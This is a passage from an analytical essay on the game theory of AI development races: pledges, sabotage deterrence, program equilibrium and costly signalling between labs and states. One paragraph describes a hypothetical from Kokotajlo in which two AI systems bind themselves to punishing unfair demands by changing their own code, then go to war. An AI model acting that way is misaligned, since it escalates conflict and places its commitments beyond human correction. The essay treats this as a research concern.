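With perfect information, the upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it. When firms doubt that their rivals are rational, having more rivals makes it harder to trust that all of them will stop, and the danger continues if even one never does. If a firm with four independent rivals needed the same 17 percent chance that all of them were rational, it would have to think each one about 65 percent likely to be rational.

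The assumption that everyone knows the hazard is harder to defend. As in Gan's payoff table, one confident firm can start a race. In the September example, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.4 would race, and a rival that puts it at 0.9 would do best to join. The firms must also agree on where the safety line is, and nobody can yet measure the point at which AI capabilities outrun safety work, so two companies could each believe that they were pacing and that the other had broken out.

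The models count only profit, so they are too pessimistic about firms that also care about the harm a disaster would do to others. Fudenberg and Koh note that such firms would find pacing easier to sustain. At a hazard of 0.4, firms that count only profit prefer a joint race. They would prefer joint pacing if each also counted an extra loss from disaster equal to a quarter of its own value under pacing. A global catastrophe would do far more harm than that, so a little concern for others could change the outcome.

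Investors and lenders, however, may push firms to keep racing. In either model, a firm that pauses loses only growth and market position. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. A company that needs rapid growth to pay for such agreements has more to lose from slowing down than either model assumes.

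## Does it help to promise restraint, or to threaten a rival that races?

In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a firm's threat to race if its rival does is easy to believe, because racing would then be in the firm's own interest. Many other threats, and most promises of restraint, are harder to believe, because the player who made them would do better not to carry them out when the time comes.

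The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people get round this problem. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...".

### Giving up options on purpose

In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer's refusal to go higher isn't convincing. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

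The bet works only if the seller learns of it before deciding. If they bargain by post, the buyer might sign a binding offer at $16,000 while the seller signs one at $19,000, and the sale falls through. Schelling compares commitment to the legal idea of the "last clear chance" to prevent an accident, which a player who commits successfully leaves to the other side. A pledge of restraint must therefore reach a rival while it can still change course.

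The bet must also be hard to undo, since otherwise the seller could pay the third person to cancel it. A company might similarly agree to pay its government a fine if it raced, but a government that feared a foreign rival could waive it.

Governments may not be equally able to bind themselves. Schelling notes that American negotiators have a firm position when a law limits what they can concede and Congress won't meet in time to change it. He adds that public opinion may not bind a democratic government and a totalitarian one in the same way.

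### Pledges with and without conditions

Suppose country 1 makes a pledge it cannot break, and country 2 sees the pledge before choosing. The table uses the payoffs given earlier for different levels of danger, with country 1's payoff first in each cell.

| Game | Country 1 will hold back whatever happens | Country 1 will hold back only if country 2 does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.6, 3.2 | 2.5, 2.5 |
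| Stag hunt | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Chicken | 0.6, 3.2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, only the conditional pledge works, because country 2 would take advantage of an unconditional one. In the stag hunt, a breakout gives country 2 a payoff of only 2.2, so it holds back after either pledge.

The two countries may rank the outcomes differently. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gives an example in which one player is tempted to exploit a cooperative move but the other would rather match it. The confident and worried countries described earlier are in this position. Without a pledge, both race and each gets 1.0. If the confident country unconditionally gives up racing, the worried one holds back too and each gets 2.5. If the worried country makes that pledge instead, the confident one still races and the worried country gets only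 0.4. The country less afraid of AI is therefore the one that needs to bind itself, and it gains by doing so.

How much enforcement a conditional pledge needs depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, country 1 would answer racing with racing anyway, so that half of the pledge is only a true statement of what it will do, which Schelling calls a warning. The other half, to hold back if country 2 does, is a real promise, because country 1 could then get 3.2 by breaking out. Only a penalty above 0.7 would stop it. In the stag hunt, country 1 wants to keep both halves, so it needs no penalty. In chicken, country 1 also needs a penalty above 0.5 for backing down when country 2 races, since it would rather wait and get 0.6 than join the race and get 0.1.

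Country 2 doesn't have to be certain that country 1 will keep its word. If country 1 would otherwise race regardless, any chance above the 21 percent calculated earlier is enough in the prisoner's dilemma. (If both countries make conditional pledges, each may wait for the other to go first.)

Commitment can also start a race. In the game of chicken, a country that irrevocably commits to racing gets a payoff of 3.2, because its rival then prefers to wait. If both countries commit before either hears of the other's decision, each gets 0.1.

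An unconditional move fails even in a stag hunt if the other players don't see it in time. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, imagines an island where people meet in pairs and expect each other to be aggressive. Two aggressive people get 20 each and two friendly people get 50 each, but someone who is friendly to an aggressive person gets nothing. An islander who acts friendly alone therefore gets 0 instead of 20. Myerson concludes that only someone the islanders accept as a leader can change what they all expect. An AI lab that slows down without telling anyone is in the same position as the friendly islander.

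When no authority can enforce a promise, Schelling also suggests splitting a large agreement into small steps, so that cheating at any step gains little and forfeits the benefits of the later steps. For example, two countries could pause AI development for a month at a time. This would not help if a month of secret progress were enough to win.

### What one lab achieves by slowing down

In Gan's model of three competing labs, one lab pledges unconditionally to use a lower share of its computing power for capability research, and the other two choose their best replies. If no lab makes a pledge, all three use 50 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

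| Research share of the lab that pledges | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs had the same limit | Part of the common limit's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The top row uses the share that the common rule would set. Some of the benefit there comes from the rivals' response. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the lab would have achieved about 20 percent of the common rule's reduction instead of 27 percent.

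The pledge also lowers the lab's own expected payoff, according to Gan's formulas. The payoff falls by about 2 percent at a research share of 10 percent, and by about 4 percent at a share of 5 percent. At the common rule's share it falls by about 21 percent, because the lab finishes roughly four years after its rivals and its chance of commercial leadership drops from 33 to about 1 percent. For a lab acting alone, a moderate limit therefore reduces risk much more relative to the payoff lost than a near-pause does. It lowers everyone's risk by 7 percentage points while reducing the lab's payoff only slightly.

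The rivals might also have sped up. When one lab drops back, each of the others has a better chance of winning the prize, which affects its choice in two ways:

- Its chance of winning moves from a third towards a half. The contest is most sensitive to speed when the odds are even, so an extra month's lead wins more than before.
- It now expects a larger payoff, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe.

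For small changes, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold rises to 3 with three labs, 8 with four and 15 with five, so rivals are less likely to slow down as the number of labs grows.

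Gan's main example has three labs and a prize worth 3 times a lab's other value, which puts it exactly on the threshold, so a slight slowdown by one lab brings no response. After a large slowdown, rivals' greater fear of losing everything has the stronger effect, and the reduction in hazard that a rival demands before accepting another month's delay falls from 8.3 to about 7.5 percentage points.

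A voluntary pledge by all three labs to follow the common rule would not hold in this model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The labs cannot make their pledges conditional on what the others do, because they set their pace only once.

### Safety pledges that developers can refuse

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models conditional pledges. It extends the model described earlier, in which developers copy whichever strategy does better. In the middle range of risk, between 33 and 78 percent, recklessness spreads even though developers would be better off if they all acted safely.

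Before each race, two developers can now sign a pledge to be safe, which takes effect only if both sign. The model has five strategies, here with plain names:

| Strategy | Signs the pledge? | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Is safe if the other signs, skips safety if not, and punishes cheats |
| Free-rider | Yes | Does the same but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Skips safety |
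| Open risk-taker | No | Skips safety |
| Independent | No | Is safe anyway |

Only cheats face punishment, which slows their development. Punishing also slows the enforcer. Open risk-takers may do as they like because they promised nothing.

Open risk-takers become most common when the risk is low, enforcers when it is in the lower part of the middle range, and independents when it is higher. Enforcers succeed because their pledge is conditional. If a developer refuses to sign, they skip safety too, so it gains no advantage over them. But some cheats survive if punishment slows the enforcer as much as it slows the cheat.

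Han and colleagues compare voluntary pledges with punishing everyone who skips safety. When punishment harms its targets severely and punishers lose little by imposing it, developers take precautions even at low risk, where the group would gain from moving faster. When punishers lose a lot, many developers still skip safety at intermediate risk. Results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing. Voluntary pledges therefore work better when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. A regulator that knew the risk could apply sanctions only where they were needed.

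That advantage depends on disasters harming only the developer that caused them. If a reckless lab could cause a catastrophe for everyone, safety would be best for the group even at much lower risks of disaster, and a lab that openly refused to sign would endanger those that had signed. An enforcer that skipped safety in response would add to the danger. The model also has developers compete in pairs, but several AI companies compete at once, so a single refusal could release all the signatories from their pledges.

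### Threatening to stop a rival's project

Besides joining a race that its rival has started, a state may be able to sabotage the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. They think sabotage is easy enough that the major powers are already in roughly this position.

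Schelling defines a threat as a commitment to do something one would rather not do when the time comes. It has to be believable, but it doesn't have to hurt its target more than it hurts whoever makes it. If the threat succeeds, nobody has to carry it out.

The payoffs from the running example can show when a threat of sabotage would be believable. Suppose country 2 breaks out when it is too late for country 1 to join the race. If country 1 does nothing, it gets 0.6. If it tries to sabotage country 2's project, it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding and returning both countries to an ordinary race, worth 1.0 to each.

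1. Country 2 expects 3.2 from a breakout if nobody interferes, and 2.1 if it is certain that country 1 will try to stop it. Since restraint brings 2.5, it holds back if it thinks an attempt is more than 64 percent likely.
2. Country 1 gains 0.2 on average from making the attempt. If the attempt could start a war that would cost it 10, it should go ahead only if the chance of war is below 2 percent.
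3. If defeat would mean domination by country 2, worth −5 instead of 0.6, the attempt would gain it 3. It should then accept a chance of war of up to 30 percent.

Carrying out the threat is therefore rational if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the expected harm from the conflict it might cause. A state in that position needs no special commitment, because it is only warning of what it would do anyway. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives reasons why China might be in this position. A small American lead could grow quickly once AI automated AI research, and end in a decisive military advantage. If the United States lost control of its superintelligence instead, China would be no better off.

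When war would be too destructive for this, a state has to change its own incentives. Schelling's methods include staking one's reputation on the threat and handing the decision to someone with a reason to carry it out. The threatened response doesn't always have to be certain, though. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains that the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because a Soviet military response was likely enough that intervening wasn't worth the risk. He adds that seeming fully rational and in control of itself doesn't always help a state deter others.

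### When sabotage happens anyway

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a study for RAND, reaches a bleaker result. In its model, the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the situation less stable, even repeated play, which can sustain cooperation in a standard prisoner's dilemma. The prospects improve only when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. These risks could give both countries a reason to cooperate on keeping the technology from spreading.

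For Hendrycks and colleagues, the prospect of sabotage keeps states from bidding for dominance, but in Root's basic game, each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. This kind of sabotage cannot deter anyone, because holding back gives no protection from it. If country 2 in the example above expects the same chance of sabotage whether it races or complies, and successful sabotage leaves it with 1.0 in either case, it should race unless the sabotage is certain to succeed.

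A deterrent threat therefore has to come with a promise to leave a compliant rival alone. Schelling makes the same point about spies, who will not surrender under threat of relentless pursuit unless they also expect immunity.

### Detection, escalation and unclear red lines

Deterrence fails if states can hide their projects. The 64 percent in the example has to be the chance that a rival both notices the breakout and decides to act. IAPS lists close Chinese monitoring of American AI as a premise of the deterrence argument, but even a well-informed rival might have little time to act if a small lead can grow very quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on espionage alone.

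The threat may also encourage concealment. Schelling writes that the best defence against a threat is to do the forbidden thing before anyone has made the threat. A state that expects its rivals to object to its project therefore has a reason to hurry, hide its progress and protect its data centres. Protecting them would also weaken deterrence. Schelling observed that a country without defences against nuclear weapons has in effect given its rival hostages. Exposed data centres serve the same purpose, and a rival could no longer threaten them once they were secure.

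Sabotage could also lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the powers agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a larger attack. They also want large data centres built far from cities. If these measures work, they reduce the expected harm from carrying out the threat and so make it more believable. A state could also become more willing to act on weaker evidence.

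States could sabotage a compliant rival by mistake, because nobody has defined which projects would justify sabotage. Training a larger model might be a bid for dominance or ordinary business. Suppose country 2 expects an 80 percent chance of attempted sabotage if it breaks out, and each attempt has an even chance of success. It then does better by breaking out if it expects more than a 24 percent chance of attempted sabotage when it complies. Hendrycks and colleagues say inspections would help states tell a destabilising project from a data centre that runs consumer services. They concede that thresholds and surveillance are "wicked problems", which have no clean solution. Inspections can show what a data centre is doing, but the states would still have to agree on how much capability is too much.

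An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that the prize is too large for deterrence to work, because it puts both states in the suicide region described earlier, where each would rather launch an unsafe system than let its rival go first. The running example supports part of this. With a breakout worth 3.2, the combined chance that a rival attempts sabotage and succeeds has to be above 32 percent for deterrence to work. With a breakout worth 10 and everything else unchanged, it would have to be above 83 percent. However, a larger prize for the winner can also mean a worse defeat for the loser, which makes the loser's threat of sabotage more believable because it has more reason to carry it out.

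### Reassurance and resilience

A state close to a breakthrough may do better to reassure its rivals than to hurry. Schelling suggested that a nation about to acquire an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon might gain by renouncing it, if it could, because an enemy might otherwise strike first while it still had the chance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply similar reasoning to AGI, and consider preventive war especially plausible when a state cannot credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate others. An unconditional pledge, which looked foolish in the prisoner's dilemma, can therefore be in the leading state's interest if its rivals would otherwise attack.

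Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that threats of sabotage are credible and prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, focus on resilience rather than on winning the race or slowing it. They want the United States to prepare for advanced AI however it develops, partly by finding ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military power.

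In the payoff table, such preparations would raise the value of waiting and lower the value of a breakout. If only the value of waiting changed, rising from 0.6 to above 1.0, a country would no longer join a race that its rival had started, but the rival would still want to start one. The rival would lose that incentive only if the preparations also lowered the value of a breakout from 3.2 to below 2.5.

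## What if each side could see how the other will decide?

If two countries each pledge to hold back only if the other does, both may hold back or both may race, and the wording of the pledges doesn't determine which. Other pairs of conditional pledges cannot both be kept. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

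One remedy is for each side to make its pledge depend on the text of the rival's pledge rather than on what the rival ends up doing. A retailer that promises to match any posted price can set its price by reading a competitor's advertisement. Similarly, a country could decide whether to race or hold back by reading the rule its rival will follow.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) applies this idea to computer programs. Each player submits a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different program.

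One such program holds back if the rival's code is identical to its own, and otherwise races. If both countries in Gan's prisoner's dilemma submit it, each gets 2.5. If one country submits a different program, it gets at most 1.0 because its rival races. This works in a single round and without a court, but only if neither country can override its program after submitting it. A functional reasoner has to judge whether its rival reasons the same way, but these programs can check by reading the rival's code.

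The check is too strict to be practical. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other race, although a comment has no effect on what a program does. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gave Filan (2026) another example in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs follow the same idea but still defect against each other.

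Looser checks are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thought the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Restraint by proof

A program can avoid these problems by examining what its rival will do instead of how its rival's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that searches for a mathematical proof that the rival will hold back against it. FairBot holds back if it finds a proof and races otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it never holds back while the rival races.

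Two FairBots seem bound to go round in circles, each trying to prove something about the other's search for a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95 percent guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. In fact both cooperate, for the following reasons:

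1. If there were a proof that both programs will hold back, each program would find that its rival will hold back, and so would hold back itself.
2. A proof of the statement "both will hold back" would therefore make the statement true. Anyone can prove this much by reading the code.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, the system can prove the statement itself.
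4. So there is a proof that both will hold back. Both programs find it and hold back.

The theorem is surprising because a proof system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. A version of the theorem also covers programs that search only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that holds back unless it can prove that its rival will race. By the same logic, two copies of this program both race, even though its rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. A proof that both will race would make both race, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

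FairBot also holds back against a rival that would hold back unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, since racing would bring a higher payoff. Their alternative, PrudentBot, holds back only if it can also prove that the rival would race against a program that always races. PrudentBot would therefore race against a country that had unconditionally renounced the AI race. That is the best reply in a prisoner's dilemma, but it adds danger that FairBot would avoid.

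It is hardest to prove things about the systems at the centre of the race, which are large neural networks. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove much about the output of such a network.

### Restraint by simulation

A program could instead run its rival's code and copy what it does. If both programs did only this, each would run the other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) breaks the loop by adding chance. With a small probability ε, its program holds back without running the rival's code. Otherwise it runs that code to find the rival's move against it, and makes the same move.

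Suppose both countries submit this program with ε at 5 percent. Country 1's program will probably run country 2's, which will probably run country 1's, and so on. Each time a program runs, it has a 5 percent chance of holding back without running another, so the chain lasts 19 simulations on average. The program that started the last simulation copies its decision to hold back, and so does every program before it in turn. Both countries therefore hold back.

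A rival that always races gets 3.2 with probability ε and 1.0 otherwise, which averages 1.0 + 2.2ε. If ε is 5 percent, that is 1.11, far below the 2.5 it could have had. Always racing is better only if ε is above 0.68. A rival that races at random some of the time can gain slightly once ε is above 0.63. If ε were 0.65, racing one time in six would raise its payoff from 2.5 to about 2.503. A low ε prevents both kinds of cheating but makes the chain of simulations longer, with an average of 99 simulations if ε is 1 percent.

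The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's last move. Here the earlier rounds are only simulated, so a country can respond to a breakout even if a real one would leave it no chance to retaliate afterward.

The two methods also work together. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot and the simulating program hold back against each other. The simulating program always holds back if its rival does, which lets FairBot prove that the simulating program will hold back. Developers who preferred different methods would therefore not have to agree on one first. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulating program occasionally holds back even against a rival that always races.

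Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. If each program must run two others and ε is 5 percent, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so their number grows without limit. A program may also be unable to determine whom to punish, because a rival that races in a simulation may have started the race or may have been punishing a third player. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers, which lets the programs limit the chain of simulations together and review the whole simulated history. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every result that Tennenholtz's programs can.

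### Too many possible agreements

Conditional commitments can support many results besides mutual restraint. Kalai and colleagues prove a "commitment folk theorem", named after similar theorems about repeated games. For any two-player game, they construct a set of conditional commitments whose equilibria include every achievable result that gives each player at least its floor. A player's floor is the lowest payoff its rival can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In Gan's game the floor is 1.0, because a country can always get at least that much by racing, and its rival can hold it to 1.0 by racing too.

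The commitments are voluntary, so either player can decline to make one and play the original game. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. Hiring the flexible lawyer is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other spouse does, and if both spouses hire one, they reach a cooperative settlement.

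Some of the other equilibria are very unequal. Country 1 might commit to break out 40 percent of the time and hold back the rest if country 2 always holds back, but to race if country 2 refuses. Country 1 would then average 2.78 and country 2 would average 1.74, which country 2 would still accept because refusing would bring it only 1.0. Country 1 could raise its share of breakouts to almost 79 percent before country 2 would do better by refusing. The theorem shows only that restraint is possible, and Kalai and colleagues add that their commitments may not be "natural" in real life.

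*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) addresses a further difficulty, private information. Its programs can base both what they disclose and how they act on the rival's program. In the earlier example of two worried countries, each raced because it saw a 40 percent chance that its rival was confident about the risks. If each program revealed its country's assessment to a rival program that did the same, each country would learn that the other was worried, so both could hold back and get 2.5 instead of 1.0. The programs would have to disclose the real assessments, because a confident country could otherwise pose as a worried one and break out.

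DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such programs can, without a mediator, reach a result where no alternative would have been better for everyone, given what each side privately knew.

### Racing to commit first

A country can gain by announcing its terms before its rival does, so both have a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about future consequences will give in to commitments they learn about, so each wants to commit before learning what the other has committed to.

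In the earlier game of chicken, a country gained by irrevocably committing to race unless its rival did the same. Suppose each country can make that commitment today or wait, and that they negotiate mutual restraint if both wait. Country 1's payoffs are then:

| | Country 2 waits | Country 2 commits today |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 commits today** | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| **Country 1 waits** | 2.5 | 0.6 |

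Country 1 does better by committing if it thinks country 2 is less than 58 percent likely to commit. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits 58 percent of the time. Each then expects a payoff of 1.39, little more than half of what it would get if both waited. There is also a 34 percent chance that they lock themselves into the race that both most want to avoid.

With more days to choose from, each country faces pressure to commit earlier. A country that expects its rival to commit on Friday has a reason to commit on Thursday. Both would benefit from learning more before they bind themselves, but each risks having to give way if it waits.

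Commitments can lead to conflict even when both sides mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands. They use slightly different formulas for a fair split, so when they meet years later, each treats the other's demand as bullying and they go to war. Rival states could make the same mistake if one thought computing power should be shared equally and the other thought the leader should keep its lead.

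One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats, so advanced AI may not either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code. He is still not certain that the problem is a big one.

*Boomerang*, one of several proposals for preventing such clashes, is a protocol that imposes a delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each side confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that decision depend on what the others decide. Two countries that had both committed to racing could then discover the clash and withdraw. The protocol helps only among those who adopt it, and a country that can still bind itself immediately has a reason not to adopt it.

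*Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) explores how programs that can read each other might replace a clash with something better for both sides. The replacement needs careful design. If the two countries agreed to toss a coin to decide who must wait whenever their commitments clashed, each would average 1.9 from a clash instead of 0.1. But committing would then be better than waiting whatever the rival did, so both would always commit. Each would average 1.9, better than 1.39 but worse than the 2.5 they would each get if both waited.

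Another proposal is for each side to make its own commitment before predicting its rival, so that the rival's plans can't influence it. The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on this, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and revised the claim to say only that a small overlap between two sides' demands doesn't have to escalate into disaster.

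### How readable are companies and states?

Companies and states have bylaws, constitutions and standing policies that others can read, and some of these work like lines of code. Oesterheld gives the example of a government's rule against negotiating with terrorists. Critch and colleagues extend the comparison by proposing a "cooperative affidavit" for two institutions that are each inclined to cooperate once they know the other will. Representatives of each institution inspect the other's policies, culture and staff. Both institutions then sign a statement that they will cooperate and attach the inspection records. Members of each institution read the statement, conclude that the other will cooperate, and so cooperate themselves.

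The affidavit is not a contract and adds no penalty, so it works only if both institutions already have the right disposition and the inspections give each good reason to believe that the other does. Hassabis described such a disposition when he told Chang in an interview that he would probably support a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. But an interview answer is much weaker evidence than a company's internal rules.

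Openness could also make matters worse. Some institutions cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict a betrayal. Critch and colleagues warn that these institutions, like the pair of programs that give each other the benefit of the doubt, might turn on each other once each can see how the other decides. They suggest that institutions change their policies before opening up, so that they cooperate when they have evidence of cooperation rather than whenever they lack evidence of betrayal.

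A treaty can settle who goes first by taking effect only after certain states have ratified it. In Gan's game, joining such a treaty resembles hiring the flexible lawyer, because a country remains free to race if its rival stays out. This assumes the treaty binds both countries once it takes effect. If many states must ratify, any one of them can block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states and has never taken effect.

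A company's published policy is easier to adopt than a treaty, but it is less like a program because the company can usually rewrite it. A rival that reads a promise to pause needs to know who could change it and how quickly. A legal charter is a better commitment if amending it requires the consent of shareholders, a regulator or a court. But charters tend to use broad terms such as "safe" or "responsible", so a rival cannot tell from the text alone how a board will apply them under pressure.

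Mistakes in reading an institution can also add up. Suppose two boards reason like Oesterheld's simulating program, with a 5 percent chance (ε) of holding back regardless of the rival, but at each step they mistake restraint for racing 5 percent of the time. These mistakes pass up the chain of simulations, so each board holds back only 51 percent of the time. With ε at 30 percent, the chain is shorter and the figure rises to 90 percent. Institutions that read each other poorly may therefore need to hold back more often regardless of what they expect the rival to do.

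The comparison with programs would be closer if companies and governments let AI systems make some of these decisions. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the "programs" could be written instructions that a language model interprets. A rival could then test the instructions by running them on the same model, but it cannot test a board of directors this way. The rival would need access to the model and some assurance that the company was using those instructions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. For an AI company, full disclosure could also give away the technology that its rivals are racing to build.

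## How can a careful developer show that it is careful?

A developer that cannot let rivals see how it makes decisions can still try to show its aims through its actions. A signal is an action that reveals something about the sender's aims because a sender with other aims would lose too much by taking it.

Suppose a rival faces one of two kinds of developer and cannot tell which:

| Developer | M | B | R | W | Best reply if the rival holds back |
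|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | hold back |
| Opportunist | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | break out |

The payoffs are those of the earlier stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma. The rival will hold back only if it believes the developer is careful. Otherwise both race, and each gets 1.0.

### Why words and money fail

A developer gives up nothing by announcing good intentions. An opportunist would make the same announcement, since a trusting rival is the easiest to exploit, so the rival learns nothing from it.

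Paying for trust doesn't help either if both kinds of developer pay the same amount, because the opportunist gains more from being trusted. The rival's trust raises the careful developer's payoff from 1.0 to 2.5, a gain of 1.5, and the opportunist's from 1.0 to 3.2, a gain of 2.2. The opportunist would therefore match any sum that a careful developer was willing to spend. A developer that spent between 1.5 and 2.2 would reveal itself as an opportunist, because only an opportunist would find that worthwhile.

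A penalty for breaking a conditional pledge works differently, because a careful developer doesn't want to break the pledge and so never incurs the penalty. As with the pledges between countries, a penalty above 0.7 is enough to make even an opportunist keep its word. The rival can then rely on the pledge even though it still cannot tell which kind of developer it faces.

The penalty has to be larger if the developer might escape it. With a 50 percent chance of escape, the penalty would have to be above 1.4.

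### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a state can make itself believed. Leaders sink costs when they pay for something now, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they don't follow through, for instance by making a public promise that voters will hold them to. According to *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010), this distinction clarified the difference between signalling and commitment, which scholars had often confused.

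In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible when one action combines both. Mobilisation does this because it costs money whatever happens and also improves a state's chances in a war.

Sunk costs suit threats better than promises of restraint. A state that cares more about a territory will usually pay more to deter an attack on it, so a large payment is evidence of resolve. But a state with worse intentions has more to gain from convincing others that it will show restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this argument to a United States that is about to acquire powerful AI and wants to assure other countries that it won't use it to threaten their survival. An aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive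 attack, so it would pay any sunk cost that a peaceful one would.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost. A sender pays instalment costs later, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign military base. It pays reducible costs at the start but can recover them by keeping its word, as with a returnable deposit.

| Kind of cost | Careful developer pays | Opportunist that breaks out pays |
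|---|---|---|
| Sunk | in full | in full |
| Instalment | in full | in full, or less if it stops paying after the breakout |
| Tied hands | nothing | in full |
| Reducible | nothing in the end | in full |

A deposit of 0.8 would deter the opportunist just as much as a fine of 0.8, and nobody would have to collect it from a company that had just won the race. In Quek's experiments, high costs of all four kinds made a sender more credible, but when costs were low, only reducible costs did. High sunk costs may therefore persuade people even when an opportunist would be willing to pay them.

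Patell and Guest identify two problems with even a well-designed penalty. First, a sum that looks large today might be trivial to whoever controls much more powerful AI. If a breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the penalty would have to be above 7.5. Second, the sender's aims can change, because new people take over or power changes the people already there. Even if a rival correctly judges that a company's chief executive is careful, it has learned little about the next one.

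They are more hopeful about rivals that are uncertain, since a signal can then help without being conclusive. Suppose a rival with the careful developer's payoffs thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it faces a careful developer. With those payoffs, it holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure. If every careful developer sends a signal, a rival that sees the signal will hold back as long as more than half of opportunists find it not worth sending.

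### Building trust in steps

Kydd (2000) concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other, despite their distrust, if they are willing to take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version of the model in which the first round matters less than the second.

An untrustworthy state that cheats in the first round loses its chance to cheat in the second. If the first round matters very little, an untrustworthy state cooperates and waits to cheat in the second, so its cooperation proves nothing. If the first round matters too much, even trustworthy states are afraid to cooperate. Between these extremes, only trustworthy states cooperate.

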